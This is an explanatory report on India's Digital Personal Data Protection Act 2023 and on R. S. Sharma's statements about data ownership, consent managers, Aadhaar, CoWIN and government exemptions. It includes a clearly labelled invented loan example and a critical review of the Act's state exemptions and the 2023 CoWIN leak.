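# R. S. Sharma on India's Data Protection Law

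## India's data protection law and Sharma's part in the debate

*The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, or DPDP Act, is India's first general law on digital personal data. Parliament passed it in August 2023 after five years of drafts, one of which the government withdrew. Most of the Act is not yet in force. The duties of companies and public bodies, and the rights of the people whose data they hold, begin in May 2027. Ram Sewak Sharma, a retired civil servant, took part in the debate over such a law mostly through interviews he gave while in office.

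Sharma was the first director general of the Unique Identification Authority of India, from July 2009 to March 2013. The authority issues Aadhaar, a 12-digit identity number linked to biometric records. From August 2015 to September 2020 he chaired the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI). In January 2021 the government called him back from retirement to lead the work on CoWIN, the national platform for booking and recording COVID-19 vaccinations. From February 2021 to January 2023 he was chief executive of the National Health Authority, which runs a public health insurance scheme and a programme to digitise health care. Running systems that a data protection law would govern gave him practical knowledge of them and a reason to defend them.

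### From the privacy judgment to the Rules

The law goes back to August 2017 and the Supreme Court's judgment in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*. Nine judges held unanimously that privacy is a fundamental right under Article 21 of the Constitution, which protects life and personal liberty, as Mukund (2024) recounts in *Guardians or Gatekeepers?* Puttaswamy, a retired judge, had gone to court over Aadhaar, which Sharma had helped to create. Sharma was at TRAI by the time of the ruling. The judgment gave Indians a constitutional right to privacy, but no general statute yet set out what a company or ministry could do with their data.

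A committee under B. N. Srikrishna, a former Supreme Court judge, produced a report and a draft bill in July 2018. According to *The Consent Regime under DPDPA, 2023*, a student explainer from Law and Other Things, the committee treated consent as a precondition for processing and wanted stronger protection for sensitive data such as caste, religion and sexual orientation. Sharma was still chairman of TRAI, which issued its own recommendations on telecom users' data that month.

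The government introduced a revised bill in December 2019, and the Lok Sabha, the lower house, referred it to a joint parliamentary committee. The largest change was to the powers of the state. *Protecting privacy*, an August 2022 editorial in Business Standard, described sweeping powers for government agencies to collect data and conduct surveillance, and noted that Srikrishna had called the new text "Orwellian". *Will India's Proposed Data Protection Law Protect Privacy and Promote Growth?* (2020), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objected that the bill relied on strengthening consent, which was unlikely to protect people well. That objection still applies after the later rewrites, since consent remains central to the Act. Sharma stayed at TRAI for nine months after the bill was introduced.

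The parliamentary committee reported in 2021, when Sharma was running CoWIN and the National Health Authority. It extended the bill to non-personal data, which does not identify anyone. Sources differ on how many changes it proposed. Business Standard gives 81 changes and 151 corrections, while Ujiyari's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2026), a set of notes for civil service candidates, gives 93 amendments and 12 recommendations. Several opposition members wrote dissents.

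On 3 August 2022 the responsible minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, withdrew the bill, and the government promised a new one instead of further amendments. Business Standard conceded in an editorial that the bill would have improved safeguards against private misuse of data, but judged that it left citizens with little protection against government snooping, and that a badly drafted law could do more harm than none. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published a new draft for consultation in November 2022, according to a timeline of the law by the consultancy EY. The new draft dropped non-personal data and covered only personal data in digital form. Sharma was at the National Health Authority throughout this period.

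The government introduced the final bill on 3 August 2023, the two houses passed it on 7 and 9 August, and the president gave assent on 11 August. The November draft would have allowed data transfers abroad only to countries on a government list, whereas the Act allows them unless the government restricts a particular country. Sharma had left the National Health Authority in January 2023.

The DPDP Rules followed more than two years later, in November 2025. They included a ninety-day limit for answering a person's request about data and a timetable for bringing the law into operation. Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), the government's explainer, reports that the consultation drew 6,915 submissions. By then Sharma had left government and was teaching technology and policy at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur.

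### How the Act works

The Act opens with two aims, the individual's right to protect personal data and the need to process such data for lawful purposes. Nath and Dhar (2026), in *An Analysis of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023*, likewise read the Act as an attempt to balance economic growth against personal autonomy.

The Act's two main terms are "data principal" and "data fiduciary". A data principal is the person the data is about; for a child, meaning anyone under eighteen, the term includes the parents or guardian. A data fiduciary is whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how to process the data. The definition of "person" includes the state, so a ministry or public authority can be a data fiduciary, as can a bank or a shopping app. On a plain reading, the term covers the bodies behind Aadhaar and CoWIN, subject to the Act's exemptions for state agencies.

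The Act covers personal data processed in India only if it was collected in digital form or digitised afterwards. It also covers processing abroad connected with offering goods or services to people in India. It exempts data that individuals process for personal or domestic purposes, and data that people have themselves made public. The Act's example of public data is a blogger revealing personal details in a post. Law and Other Things objects that the exemption for public data is very broad at a time when companies train AI systems on what people put online.

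A data fiduciary needs either consent or one of a fixed list of other grounds to process personal data. Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and given by a clear affirmative action. A notice describing the data and the purpose must come with or before the request, and the person can choose to read it in English or any of the 22 languages in the Constitution's Eighth Schedule. Consent covers only the data needed for the stated purpose. If a user agrees to share phone contacts with a telemedicine app, that agreement has no effect, because the app does not need the contacts to provide a consultation. Withdrawing consent must be about as easy as giving it. In a dispute, the data fiduciary must prove that it gave notice and obtained consent.

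These conditions are demanding on paper, but whether they protect anyone depends partly on people reading the notices. Law and Other Things makes the Carnegie paper's doubt more concrete by citing an estimate by researchers McDonald and Cranor that reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take 244 hours a year. The rules on necessity and proof don't depend on a careful reader, so the estimate is a stronger objection to the notice than to the whole scheme.

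Section 7 lists the "legitimate uses" for which a data fiduciary does not need full consent. The first is the purpose for which a person volunteered the data, as when a customer gives a pharmacy a phone number to receive a receipt. Others cover employment, compliance with court orders, medical emergencies and disasters. Several concern the state. A government body may, for example, use data that a pregnant woman supplied for a maternity benefit to check whether she qualifies for another. It may also process data to perform its functions under any law. A separate clause permits processing to provide health services during an epidemic, and would probably have covered CoWIN had the Act been in force in 2021.

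A data principal whose data is processed by consent, or because they volunteered it, can ask for a summary of the data and the names of those who received it, and can have errors corrected and data erased. The Act does not keep the Srikrishna committee's separate tier for sensitive data. Medical records and delivery addresses come under the same general rules, although the government can designate a data fiduciary as "significant", partly because of how sensitive its data is. A significant data fiduciary must also appoint a data protection officer in India and an independent auditor, and carry out regular impact assessments.

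Complaints go first to the data fiduciary and then to the Data Protection Board of India, which inquires into breaches and imposes penalties. The central government appoints the Board's chairperson and members for two-year terms and may reappoint them. Critics doubt that this is compatible with the Act's requirement that the Board function as an independent body. Law and Other Things notes that the government also sets up the committee that recommends candidates, and that the Board's independence is among the issues in petitions now before the Supreme Court. Appeals go to the Telecom Disputes Settlement and Appellate Tribunal, which Parliament created under the telecom regulator's statute.

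The heaviest penalty, up to ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees), is for failing to take reasonable security safeguards against a data breach. Failing to report a breach to the Board or to the people affected can cost up to ₹200 crore, as can violating the rules on children's data. Violating the extra duties of significant data fiduciaries can cost up to ₹150 crore, and most other violations up to ₹50 crore. Data principals also have duties, such as not filing frivolous complaints, and can be fined up to ₹10,000 for violating them. The Board can impose a penalty only if it finds the violation "significant". The money goes to the Consolidated Fund, the government's general account, and the Act gives victims of a breach no compensation.

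### What is in force in December 2026

The government brought the Act into operation in three stages, all counted from 13 November 2025.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions, the legal existence of the Board, the power to make rules, and an amendment to the Right to Information Act |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, the intermediaries through which people will give and withdraw consent |
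| 13 May 2027 | Notice and consent, the permitted uses, duties of data fiduciaries, rights of data principals, exemptions, complaints, appeals and penalties |

In December 2026, a person in India cannot yet use the Act to demand the erasure of data, and the Board cannot fine a company for a leak. The older rule, Section 43A of the Information Technology Act, remains in force until May 2027. Under it, a company that is negligent with sensitive personal data may have to pay compensation. The change to the Right to Information Act has applied since the first day. It lets public authorities refuse requests for personal information on broader grounds than before, although the Press Information Bureau points out that they may still disclose such information where the public interest outweighs the harm.

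A footnote in the official text of the Act inconsistently places sections 36 and 37, on the government's powers to demand information and to block services, in both the first and last stages of commencement. The commencement notice, which MYND Integrated Solutions' *G.S.R. 843(E)* (2025) reproduces, leaves them out of the first stage, so they appear not to take effect until 2027.

The timetable has held so far. In October 2026 the government used its power to remove difficulties in applying the Act, but the resulting order dealt with consent for children and people with disabilities, and with audits, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026). IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reports that the ministry repeated the date of 13 May 2027 in a statement on 14 November. The ministry also announced then that companies could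 now apply to the Board to become consent managers.

The Board that is to receive those applications had no members. Rijo (2026) observed in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* that the announcement named none. The ministry had invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May, but an official conceded that the appointments were not final as of 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). On 26 November, Verma (2026) asked in *DPDP Dilemma* whether the Board was ready. The Act protects the Board's decisions from challenge over a vacancy, but that protection is of little use while the Board has no members to make decisions. If the posts stay empty until May, people will gain rights that no working body can enforce.

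### The record of Sharma's views

The interviews in which Sharma dealt most directly with data protection law date from 2018 to 2021. He gave the earlier ones as chairman of TRAI and the later ones while in charge of CoWIN and the National Health Authority. In July 2018, while at TRAI, he made his best-known gesture, publishing his own Aadhaar number on Twitter and daring readers to harm him with it. The gesture is evidence of how he saw the risks of Aadhaar, but it is little guide to what he wanted in a statute. TRAI's formal recommendations are the position of an authority with several members, so only his own statements can show how far he shared each point.

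The main document from Sharma's retirement is a 2026 submission that invokes the DPDP Act. He has no known column or interview devoted to the Act, and he is not on record about the delay in appointing the Board. His fullest remarks therefore concern bills that never became law. Some of what he discussed then, above all consent, survived into the Act, but his approval or criticism of a 2018 or 2019 draft cannot be taken as his view of the Act, which Parliament passed after he had left office.

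## User ownership of data, consent managers and business use

As chairman of TRAI, Sharma argued that personal data belongs to the user and that privacy means the user's control over it. He complained that many privacy policies had nothing to do with privacy and that companies mainly used them to ask which data they could take from users. Zee Business' *TRAI Chairman RS Sharma asks companies to maintain privacy of consumers' data* reports that he wanted apps and websites to seek permission for every specific use, and to ask again before using the data for another purpose.

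### Owners and custodians

TRAI made the fuller argument in *Privacy, Security and Ownership of the Data in the Telecom Sector* (16 July 2018), which recommended that users own their personal data and that the companies holding it be treated as "mere custodians" without primary rights over it. The argument starts from unequal bargaining power. People accept long, one-sided contracts because refusing means losing the service, and they buy phones with preinstalled apps that they cannot delete. Some apps also collect far more data than they need. TRAI's example was a torch app that asks for access to the camera, microphone and contact list, although it only has to connect the battery to the camera flash.

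TRAI's remedies included separate consent for each purpose, a ban on pre-ticked boxes, short contracts in several languages, and a right to have data deleted. It also recommended data portability, the right to move one's data between services. Bank customers could already use their transaction history to get services from a competing provider, and TRAI wanted something similar for telecom users.

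This last point is the strongest part of the case. A person with no property and no credit card may still have years of phone records that show regular payments. The phone company can profit from those records, but the customer usually has no way to show them to anyone else.

The Act, however, gives people a right to protect their data without making them its owners. TRAI's idea of ownership was also unusual. It wrote that privacy should not be treated solely as a property right, and that a complete transfer of a person's rights over their data would be untenable because the person could then lose the use of it. A car's owner can sell it outright, but what TRAI called ownership is closer to a set of rights that people cannot sign away.

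Ownership is also a poor fit for data that concerns several people. A contact list contains other people's phone numbers, and a phone company needs its customers' payment records for its own accounts. The law can give people rights to see, correct and erase data without naming a single owner, and the Act grants all of these rights in some form.

More seriously, the Act gives people no right to data portability. A customer will be able to ask a phone company for a summary of the data it holds, but cannot use the Act to make the company send usable records to a lender. The law therefore does more for the part of the 2018 argument about protection than for the part about people profiting from their own data.

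### The dispute over TRAI's powers

TRAI regulates telecom companies, but it wanted the government to apply the privacy rules in telecom licences to devices, operating systems, browsers and apps as well, until India had a general data protection law. Matthan, Venkataraman and Patri (2017) had already warned TRAI that setting standards for the whole digital economy was outside its remit. Their paper, *Privacy, Security and Ownership of Data in the Telecom Sector*, was a submission from the Takshashila Institution, a think tank. They thought several of TRAI's questions belonged with the IT ministry.

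The reaction in July 2018 was harsher. In *TRAI recommendations on data privacy raises eyebrows*, Agarwal and Aulakh (2018) cite an IT ministry official who told them that the interim rules made no sense because they would have no legal mandate. Industry bodies for internet companies and handset makers called the recommendations illegal and accused TRAI of acting too soon, before the Srikrishna committee had reported. Swaraj Paul Barooah of the Centre for Internet and Society, a research group, saw nothing in telecoms that needed urgent interim action and feared that such action might delay the wider privacy framework.

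Sharma replied that his job was to protect telecom consumers, and that this included protecting their data. He denied that he wanted to bring app and device makers under his jurisdiction. He argued that because those companies were following no law, the telecom rules should apply to them until the government produced a broad framework.

His reply answers the charge of a power grab fairly well, because TRAI was advising the government and left several of the largest questions, including the duties of companies that control data, to the Srikrishna committee. The official's objection is harder to answer. Telecom companies must follow privacy conditions under their licences, but app developers hold no such licence, so the government would have needed some other legal basis to regulate them. Sharma also overstated the gap in the law, since Section 43A of the Information Technology Act already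 covered companies that handled sensitive data such as passwords and medical records, although TRAI considered its penalties too low to deter anyone.

Events have supported Sharma on timing. His critics wanted to wait for a law whose draft was almost ready, but its main duties will not begin until May 2027, almost nine years after TRAI proposed its stopgap.

### From account aggregators to consent managers

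To control each use of their data, people need a practical way to give permission and take it back. India first built one for finance. Under Reserve Bank of India rules of 2016, licensed companies called account aggregators securely transfer a customer's financial records between institutions, for example from a bank to a lender, with the customer's consent. The customer consents through a standard electronic document called a "consent artefact". Basu and Sonkar write in *Regulating Consent Managers in India* that this document contains what a person needs to know to make an informed choice, such as the purpose and the third parties who will receive the data. The Reserve Bank does not let aggregators run any other business.

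In July 2018 TRAI asked for a telecom version that would let users revoke their consent. The Srikrishna committee's draft had no such intermediary, but the 2019 bill added one for all personal data and called it a consent manager. AZB & Partners' *Consent Managers under India's DPDP Act and DPDP Rules* (2026) traces the idea to account aggregators and to the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), a technical design for sharing data by consent. TRAI's proposal came before the 2019 bill, but that alone does not show that it influenced the drafters.

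ELP's *Consent Manager under the DPDP Act* (2026) explains that three provisions of section 6 of the Act set out the consent manager's role. A person may give, manage, review or withdraw consent through a consent manager. The consent manager is accountable to that person, must act on their behalf and must register with the Data Protection Board. ELP describes the role as "data blind", meaning that the company handles the consent without seeing the data. Rijo contrasts consent managers with the consent tools common on European websites, which work for the site that installs them.

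Only a company incorporated in India with a net worth of at least ₹2 crore (20 million rupees) and enough technical, operational and financial capacity can apply to be a consent manager. According to an explainer on Mondaq, its managers also need a clean record, and it must have ways to avoid conflicts of interest with data fiduciaries. The Board may make inquiries before it decides. If it accepts the company, it publishes the company's details on its website.

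The rule on conflicts addresses a danger that Basu and Sonkar described while the 2019 bill was before Parliament. A social media company could set up its own consent manager and use it to approve the company's requests for data and withdraw consent from its competitors. Other tests leave the Board much discretion. In *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*, Chandola, Ajaykumar and Tyagi (2025) objected that the draft Rules required the Board to judge the "general character" of an applicant's management without explaining how. They also found no standards for making different consent managers work together. The Board can suspend or cancel a registration, and Lall and Lal (2025) write in *Decrypting India's Data Protection Regime* that the Act's fines will also apply to consent managers.

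Account aggregators will continue under the Reserve Bank's separate rules, so a lender may have to satisfy both those rules and the Act. LiveLaw's *One Function, Two Rulebooks* (2026) examines this overlap. SecureDApp, which sells consent software to banks, warns in an announcement carried by Milwaukee Sun that consent given through an account aggregator does not meet all of a lender's obligations under the Act. The company has an interest in making compliance sound difficult, but the distinction is sensible, because agreeing to share a bank statement for one loan does not cover everything else a lender does with a customer's data.

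No company appears to have registered as a consent manager by early December 2026. Even a registered company could not act for anyone before May 2027.

### An illustrative loan application

In this invented example, set in 2028, a tailor called Meena applies for a ₹20,000 loan to buy a sewing machine. She has no credit history, but she has topped up her prepaid phone every month. Her phone company and the lender both use the same consent manager.

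1. Through the consent manager, the lender asks for the dates and amounts of Meena's recharges over the past year. It gives one purpose, assessing this loan, and asks to use the records for thirty days. It does not ask for her contacts or call records.
2. Meena reads the request in Hindi and approves it. The consent manager keeps a record of what she agreed to.
3. The phone company sends the recharge records in encrypted form. The consent manager passes them to the lender but cannot read them.
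4. The lender assesses the application. If it wants to use the records to sell her insurance, it must ask again.
5. On the tenth day Meena withdraws her consent through the consent manager. The lender must stop using the records within a reasonable time and erase them, unless a law requires it to keep them.

Withdrawing consent does not undo what the lender lawfully did before the tenth day. If the lender rejected Meena on the fifth day because her recharges looked irregular, the rejection stands.

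The example also depends on the phone company's cooperation. Mondaq expects companies to connect to consent managers if the service becomes popular, and notes that a company cannot refuse a valid consent merely because it came through one. But Meena's consent allows the phone company to share her records and does not require it to. A phone company that also sells loans would have a reason to withhold her records from a competing lender.

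### Consent in health records

By October 2021, Sharma was at the National Health Authority, expanding a digital health programme, built on similar ideas, from six union territories to the whole country. In *Vaccine hesitancy has more or less gone*, an interview with Mookerji and Chitravanshi (2021), he described a design in which patients' records stay where they are rather than in a central store, and patients decide when to retrieve them or let others see them. He compared the planned network to UPI, India's instant payment system, in which customers need not use their own bank's app.

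Sharma based the design on "the consent of the owner of the data", using the same language of ownership as TRAI. His conclusion that the system raised no privacy concern goes too far. Keeping records in many places limits the damage from any one leak, but every hospital still has to protect its own files. A sick person may also feel unable to refuse when a hospital asks for consent.

In the same interview, Sharma called the health ID voluntary and said that people who wanted no assistance could create one with a mobile number instead of Aadhaar. But his authority had made Aadhaar compulsory for Ayushman Bharat, the public health insurance scheme. The freedom to refuse Aadhaar therefore depended on whether people could pay for their own treatment.

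### When people do not read or cannot refuse

Matthan and colleagues had raised a more general objection to consent in 2017, arguing that frequent requests tire people out and that companies use the resulting agreement to limit their own liability. They wanted the law to give people certain rights over their data whether or not they had consented, and to hold companies responsible for harm unless the companies could prove they had taken due care. Independent auditors would examine how companies used data, since few people could trace a harm to its cause themselves.

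TRAI accepted part of this. It wanted companies to remain accountable for unintended harm even after a user had consented, and it opposed denying an entire service to someone who refused blanket consent. It still made consent central because it considered individuals the best judges of how sensitive their own information is.

Sharma's remedy was to make permissions more specific. That would help with the torch app, since most people can see that a torch does not need their contacts. But it would also produce more requests, which could worsen consent fatigue. Consent managers may help by putting the requests in one place. Basu and Sonkar thought this was perhaps why the 2019 bill included consent managers, but they wanted research and possibly trials to find out whether this approach would work.

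Neither remedy helps much when whoever requests the data controls something the user needs. If Meena declines to share her recharge history, the lender can refuse her the loan. If most applicants with good records share them, lenders may treat a refusal as a bad sign, which would make sharing compulsory in practice.

A better reply, though not Sharma's, is to restrict what data companies may request. According to the SecureDApp announcement, the Reserve Bank's 2025 digital lending rules require lenders to collect only the data they need and bar lending apps from reading files and call logs. Such a ban protects even borrowers who would consent to any request.

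### Advertising and logins on public Wi-Fi

Sharma's most recent statement on the commercial use of data is his *Response to TRAI Consultation Paper No. 07/2026* (12 May 2026), which concerns public Wi-Fi. He wrote it in a personal capacity, but he had started the scheme it discusses, PM-WANI, while chairman of TRAI. Under PM-WANI, tea stalls and small shops sell internet access for as little as ₹5 a day, and companies called aggregators handle the logins and payments. India has about 410,000 of these hotspots. Sharma (2026) wants many more and argues that the shops need additional sources of income.

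He would let shops and aggregators sell login-page advertising, location-based services and anonymised visitor counts, all subject to the DPDP Act. He also suggests "targeted analytics (with consent)" at stations, malls and stadiums. This is consistent with his earlier position, since he never opposed making money from data people had agreed to share.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as "anonymised". The Act does not apply to data that cannot identify anyone, so a shop with properly anonymised visitor counts would have few duties. But in 2018, under Sharma's chairmanship, TRAI warned that modern computing could be used to re-identify people in supposedly anonymous data, and that a device's network address could become personal data when combined with subscriber details. A Wi-Fi hotspot handles such addresses whenever a phone connects. TRAI proposed a study to set standards for anonymisation,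 but the 2026 submission proposes no such standards.

For logins, Sharma proposes that a user prove their identity once and receive a pseudonymous token, a temporary code that stands in for their name. The token could come from Aadhaar or from DigiLocker, the government's online document store. Every other aggregator would have to accept it without repeating the identity check, so fewer companies would need to collect identity documents. A token that worked everywhere could still let someone link a person's visits to different hotspots. Much of that risk depends on how long the token lasts, which the submission doesn't specify.

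He rejects a single central platform for logins and payments. He argues that it would create a single point of failure, let its operator take a share of small shops' revenue, raise equipment costs and close an open system. He does not mention privacy among these reasons, although a federated design would also avoid collecting every user's login history in one place. He prefers coordination by a neutral non-profit modelled on the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI.

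### Innovation, compliance costs and the Act

None of these statements gives an overall verdict on the Act or on the drafts of 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2022. Sharma replied to TRAI's critics in July 2018, before the Srikrishna committee published its draft. In October 2021, with a bill before a parliamentary committee, he defended the health system by citing its design and the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling on Aadhaar, but did not discuss the bill. The 2026 submission treats the Act as a condition businesses must meet and does not assess it.

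In 2018 TRAI argued that new businesses need data and that excessive regulatory costs could hold back their growth, but also that people would share valuable data only with companies they trusted. Industry groups thought TRAI had struck the wrong balance. They told Agarwal and Aulakh that limiting data collection to the minimum and banning the use of metadata to identify people would together damage data businesses in India.

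Sharma's own concern about costs is clearest in the Wi-Fi submission, where he writes about very small firms. He wants aggregators to handle data retention and lawful interception so that shopkeepers do not have to. He opposes lists of approved devices because they would raise costs and exclude small suppliers, and he credits UPI's growth partly to an enabling regulator in its early years. These points concern telecom rules, so it would be a guess to conclude that he considers the DPDP Act too expensive to follow. In the submission, he asks for simpler taxes, cheaper credit and lighter telecom rules for these shopkeepers, but not for an exemption from the Act.

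## Government exemptions and the security of state databases

In July 2018 Sharma listed "legitimate exceptions" among six subjects on which TRAI would make no recommendation. He is not known to have commented since on exempting the state from a data protection law. He has spoken far more about the security of government databases, usually to defend ones he helped build. His assurances matter more under the DPDP Act because it lets the central government decide which of its own agencies must comply.

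### What the Act lets the state do

Section 7 allows a government body that provides a subsidy, benefit, service, certificate, licence or permit to reuse data that a person supplied for another benefit. The body can also use a government database that the central government has designated for this purpose, even if the people in it never consented. For example, a welfare department could search a designated land register for farmers who qualify for a grant. This would spare poor families some paperwork, but they would have no say over which departments saw their records. The DPDP Rules require the department to use only the data it needs and to keep it secure.

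Section 17(2)(a) goes much further by letting the central government exempt any "instrumentality of the State" from the Act. The government may name an agency for this exemption in the interests of sovereignty, state security, foreign relations or public order, or to prevent incitement to related offences (Indian Kanoon, *Section 17(2)(a) in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, 2023). The clause does not make clear whether these interests limit what the agency can do outside the Act or are only the government's reason for naming it. On the second reading, even the agency's payroll records would be exempt. The clause also exempts the central government's own processing of any data that a named agency passes to it, without specifying a purpose.

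ELP's *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026) describes the result of exempting an agency as a "regulatory vacuum" for the people whose data it holds. They have no right to notice and cannot go to the Board, because no provision applies that the agency could breach.

Some exemption is unavoidable, because police cannot ask a suspect for consent. But section 17(1)(c) already lifts most duties when a body processes data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence, while keeping the duty to take reasonable security safeguards. An agency exempt under section 17(2)(a) does not have even that duty. Securing a file against theft does not alert the person it describes, so it is hard to see how lifting the security duty helps national security.

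State bodies are also exempt from some requirements without any notification. ELP notes that after a person withdraws consent, they need not erase that person's data, even if they no longer need it. For five years after the law takes effect, the government can exempt any data fiduciary, public or private, from any provision.

Section 36 lets the central government demand information from the Board, a data fiduciary or an intermediary such as a social media platform. Under Rule 23(2), the fiduciary or intermediary must keep the demand secret from the person concerned if disclosure is likely to affect India's sovereignty or security.

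Section 44(3) amends the Right to Information Act of 2005, which lets citizens request records from public authorities. Fox Mandal's *SC Hears Petitions Challenging DPDP Act Provisions Diluting the RTI* (2026) compares the old and new versions. Officials could previously withhold personal information if it had no relationship to public activity or interest, or if releasing it would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. They still had to release it if the larger public interest justified disclosure. The exemption now covers all "information which relates to personal information". Parliament also deleted a line that gave citizens access to any information officials could not deny to legislators.

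### How the security exemption widened

| Text | How the state obtains the exemption | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 draft, section 42 | Parliament passes a law authorising the processing, which must be necessary and proportionate | Fair and reasonable processing; security safeguards |
| 2019 bill, clause 35 | The central government issues an order with written reasons, if it finds the exemption "necessary or expedient" | Any provisions the order leaves in place, and the safeguards and oversight set by rules |
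| 2023 Act, section 17(2)(a) | The central government names the agency in a notification | Nothing in the Act |

The 2018 draft required Parliament to act before an agency could be exempted from the law. Parliament of India's *Bill No. 373 of 2019* (2019) moved that decision to the government but still required it to record its reasons, which a court could have examined. The Act contains neither requirement. The 2019 bill also had a clause on offences by the state, but the 2022 draft removed it along with all criminal penalties.

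Anirudh Burman of Carnegie India liked much of that draft, but he called the exemption for government agencies perhaps the major continuing disappointment (*New data bill carries one disappointment from previous versions*, ThePrint, 2022). The exemption, like most of the Act, is not yet in force.

### Sharma's defence of state systems

Sharma defends these systems by pointing to their design. Early in 2021, in ThePrint's *Co-WIN isn't fashion but a necessity, says RS Sharma*, he said that CoWIN collected minimal data, none of it sensitive, and encrypted it. It stored a person's name, age and gender, and which vaccine they had received, when and where. He gave a use for each item. For example, the system used the date of the first dose to decide when to send a reminder about the second.

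He traced this approach to Aadhaar. In an interview published by Scroll.in in 2021, he recalled that many people had wanted Aadhaar to record caste, place of birth, economic status and ration card numbers. The designers refused because the system existed only to establish identity. He said this restraint helped Aadhaar pass the Supreme Court's review. The court upheld Aadhaar in 2018 but struck down a provision that had let private companies use the number to check identities.

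Sharma wanted government databases, like health records, to stay separate. He told ThePrint that a breach would then affect only one of them. In the same interview he suggested linking databases to Aadhaar to remove false beneficiaries. The two ideas conflict to some extent, because a number that appears in many databases makes them easier to join, including for someone who has stolen copies.

Sharma objects to systems that are "made for one purpose and start doing others", a stricter position than section 7, which permits a good deal of reuse. He has not made this comparison himself, and he did not hold CoWIN to the same standard. When ThePrint asked how the database would be used after the vaccination drive, he mentioned contacting people about boosters and left the rest to the government.

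### The Aadhaar dare

In July 2018, Sharma published his Aadhaar number as a dare, to disprove the theory that Aadhaar compromises privacy. Within days, people had posted his home address, mobile numbers and PAN (tax identification number). Someone deposited one rupee in one of his bank accounts to show what was possible.

The Unique Identification Authority replied that these details were already public and had not come from its database. Sharma said that nobody could use them to harm him. The claim about the database was probably right, since nothing that emerged shows that the number gave anyone access to it. But most of his critics were worried about how much a stranger could piece together about a person from a number and some searching, and strangers had found quite a lot about Sharma.

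Sharma was also an unusual test subject. He was a senior official, and his bank and phone company knew the whole country was watching, which gave him protection that a farm labourer lacks. That he came to no harm over a few days is weak evidence about the safety of more than a billion Aadhaar numbers.

In December 2020 it emerged that someone had used Sharma's Aadhaar number to register him falsely for PM-Kisan, a scheme that pays farmers ₹6,000 a year. The money went into his account although he was not eligible. Sharma fairly blamed the state government for failing to verify the application, but that failure does not show he was right to publish his number as a dare. A published identity number is dangerous partly because some office will accept it without checking. The public lost money rather than Sharma, but a poorer person in his position might have spent the payment before officials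 asked for it back.

### CoWIN and the leak of 2023

CoWIN held more personal data than Sharma's interviews suggest. According to the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group cited in Inc42's *No Privacy Policy For CoWin App, India's Health Ministry Says*, registration also required a mobile number and a photo identity document. Sharma told Scroll.in that the system checked such a document, but he counted only name, gender and year of birth as data collected. The phone and document numbers are more useful to a fraudster than a name, gender or year of birth. Inc42 also reports that the health ministry said it could not provide a privacy policy for the app because only administrators had access to it.

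Sharma told Scroll.in that the data was "absolutely safe" and joked that he would not reveal where it was in case someone attacked it. When hackers claimed in June 2021 to be selling the records of 150 million people, he called the claim baseless, according to National Herald's *CoWIN data leak*, while the government asked its computer emergency team to investigate. In 2022 he said that CoWIN had never suffered a security breach.

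In June 2023, some months after Sharma left the National Health Authority, a bot on the messaging app Telegram began giving out people's records. The Quint reports that users only had to enter a phone number or an Aadhaar number. The records included names, passport and voter numbers, and vaccination status. Politicians from several parties and the top civil servant at the health ministry were among those exposed. Context, a Thomson Reuters Foundation news site, reports that Sharma was too.

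The government first said on 12 June that the reports had no basis and were "mischievous". Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, then said that the bot drew on a database of previously stolen data and that CoWIN did not appear to have been "directly breached". Days later, Delhi police announced two arrests. Context reported a month later that the government had released no details of its investigation.

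National Herald argues that Chandrasekhar's account contradicts Sharma's, because stolen data implies an earlier theft. The accounts conflict only if the data was stolen from CoWIN, which Chandrasekhar did not say. Still, the bot returned people's vaccination status together with the identity documents they had given at registration, and the most likely source of that combination is some copy of CoWIN's records. Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation asked whom the data had been stolen from and when.

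The health ministry maintained that nobody could reach the data without a one-time password. But vaccinators also used the platform, and Sharma had described how outside apps could connect to it with a key. The promised encryption would stop someone who copied the stored files from reading them, but not someone who misused a valid login, because the system decrypts records for any logged-in user. Whether the leak happened through a misused login has not been established.

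The Act would require CoWIN's operator to protect data and report breaches, unless the government had exempted it. This is an advance for public databases, since the older Section 43A covers only companies. But a fine on a central ministry would be a weaker penalty than it appears, because it would only move public money from one government account to another.

### The critics and the government's reply

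Venkatesh Nayak, a veteran right-to-information campaigner, filed the first of the current Supreme Court petitions in February 2026. In an interview with the journalist Betwa Sharma (2026), in *The Data Protection Act Is Critical For Privacy*, Nayak argued that the state wants ever more transparency from citizens while becoming less transparent itself. Customers will be able to ask Amazon what data it holds about them, but a government agency can cite security and refuse such a request.

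On surveillance, the petition objects that the crime and security exemptions have no independent review and that section 36 states no purpose for which the government may demand information. The second objection is slightly unfair, since the section refers to the purposes of the Act and a schedule to the Rules lists some purposes. But state security is on that list, and no judge decides whether a particular demand is necessary.

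The petitioners object to the government's control over appointments to the Board partly because the government is likely to appear before it. If the Board had existed in 2023, government appointees would have had to decide whether to rule against a ministry in a complaint about CoWIN. Burman wanted the law to fix members' qualifications and protect their tenure, although he was glad that it dropped the powerful regulator proposed in earlier bills, which he thought intrusive.

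Nayak's best example on transparency involves PM-Kisan, the scheme in which someone falsely enrolled Sharma. Nayak used the Right to Information Act to ask how often ineligible farmers had received money, and learned that more than ₹1,300 crore (13 billion rupees) had gone to them. An appellate authority ordered that their names be published village by village, and an activist in West Bengal used the information to demand that officials remove ineligible people from the list. Nayak fears that officials will now release only totals, which would show that fraud exists but would not let neighbours point out who is not a farmer.

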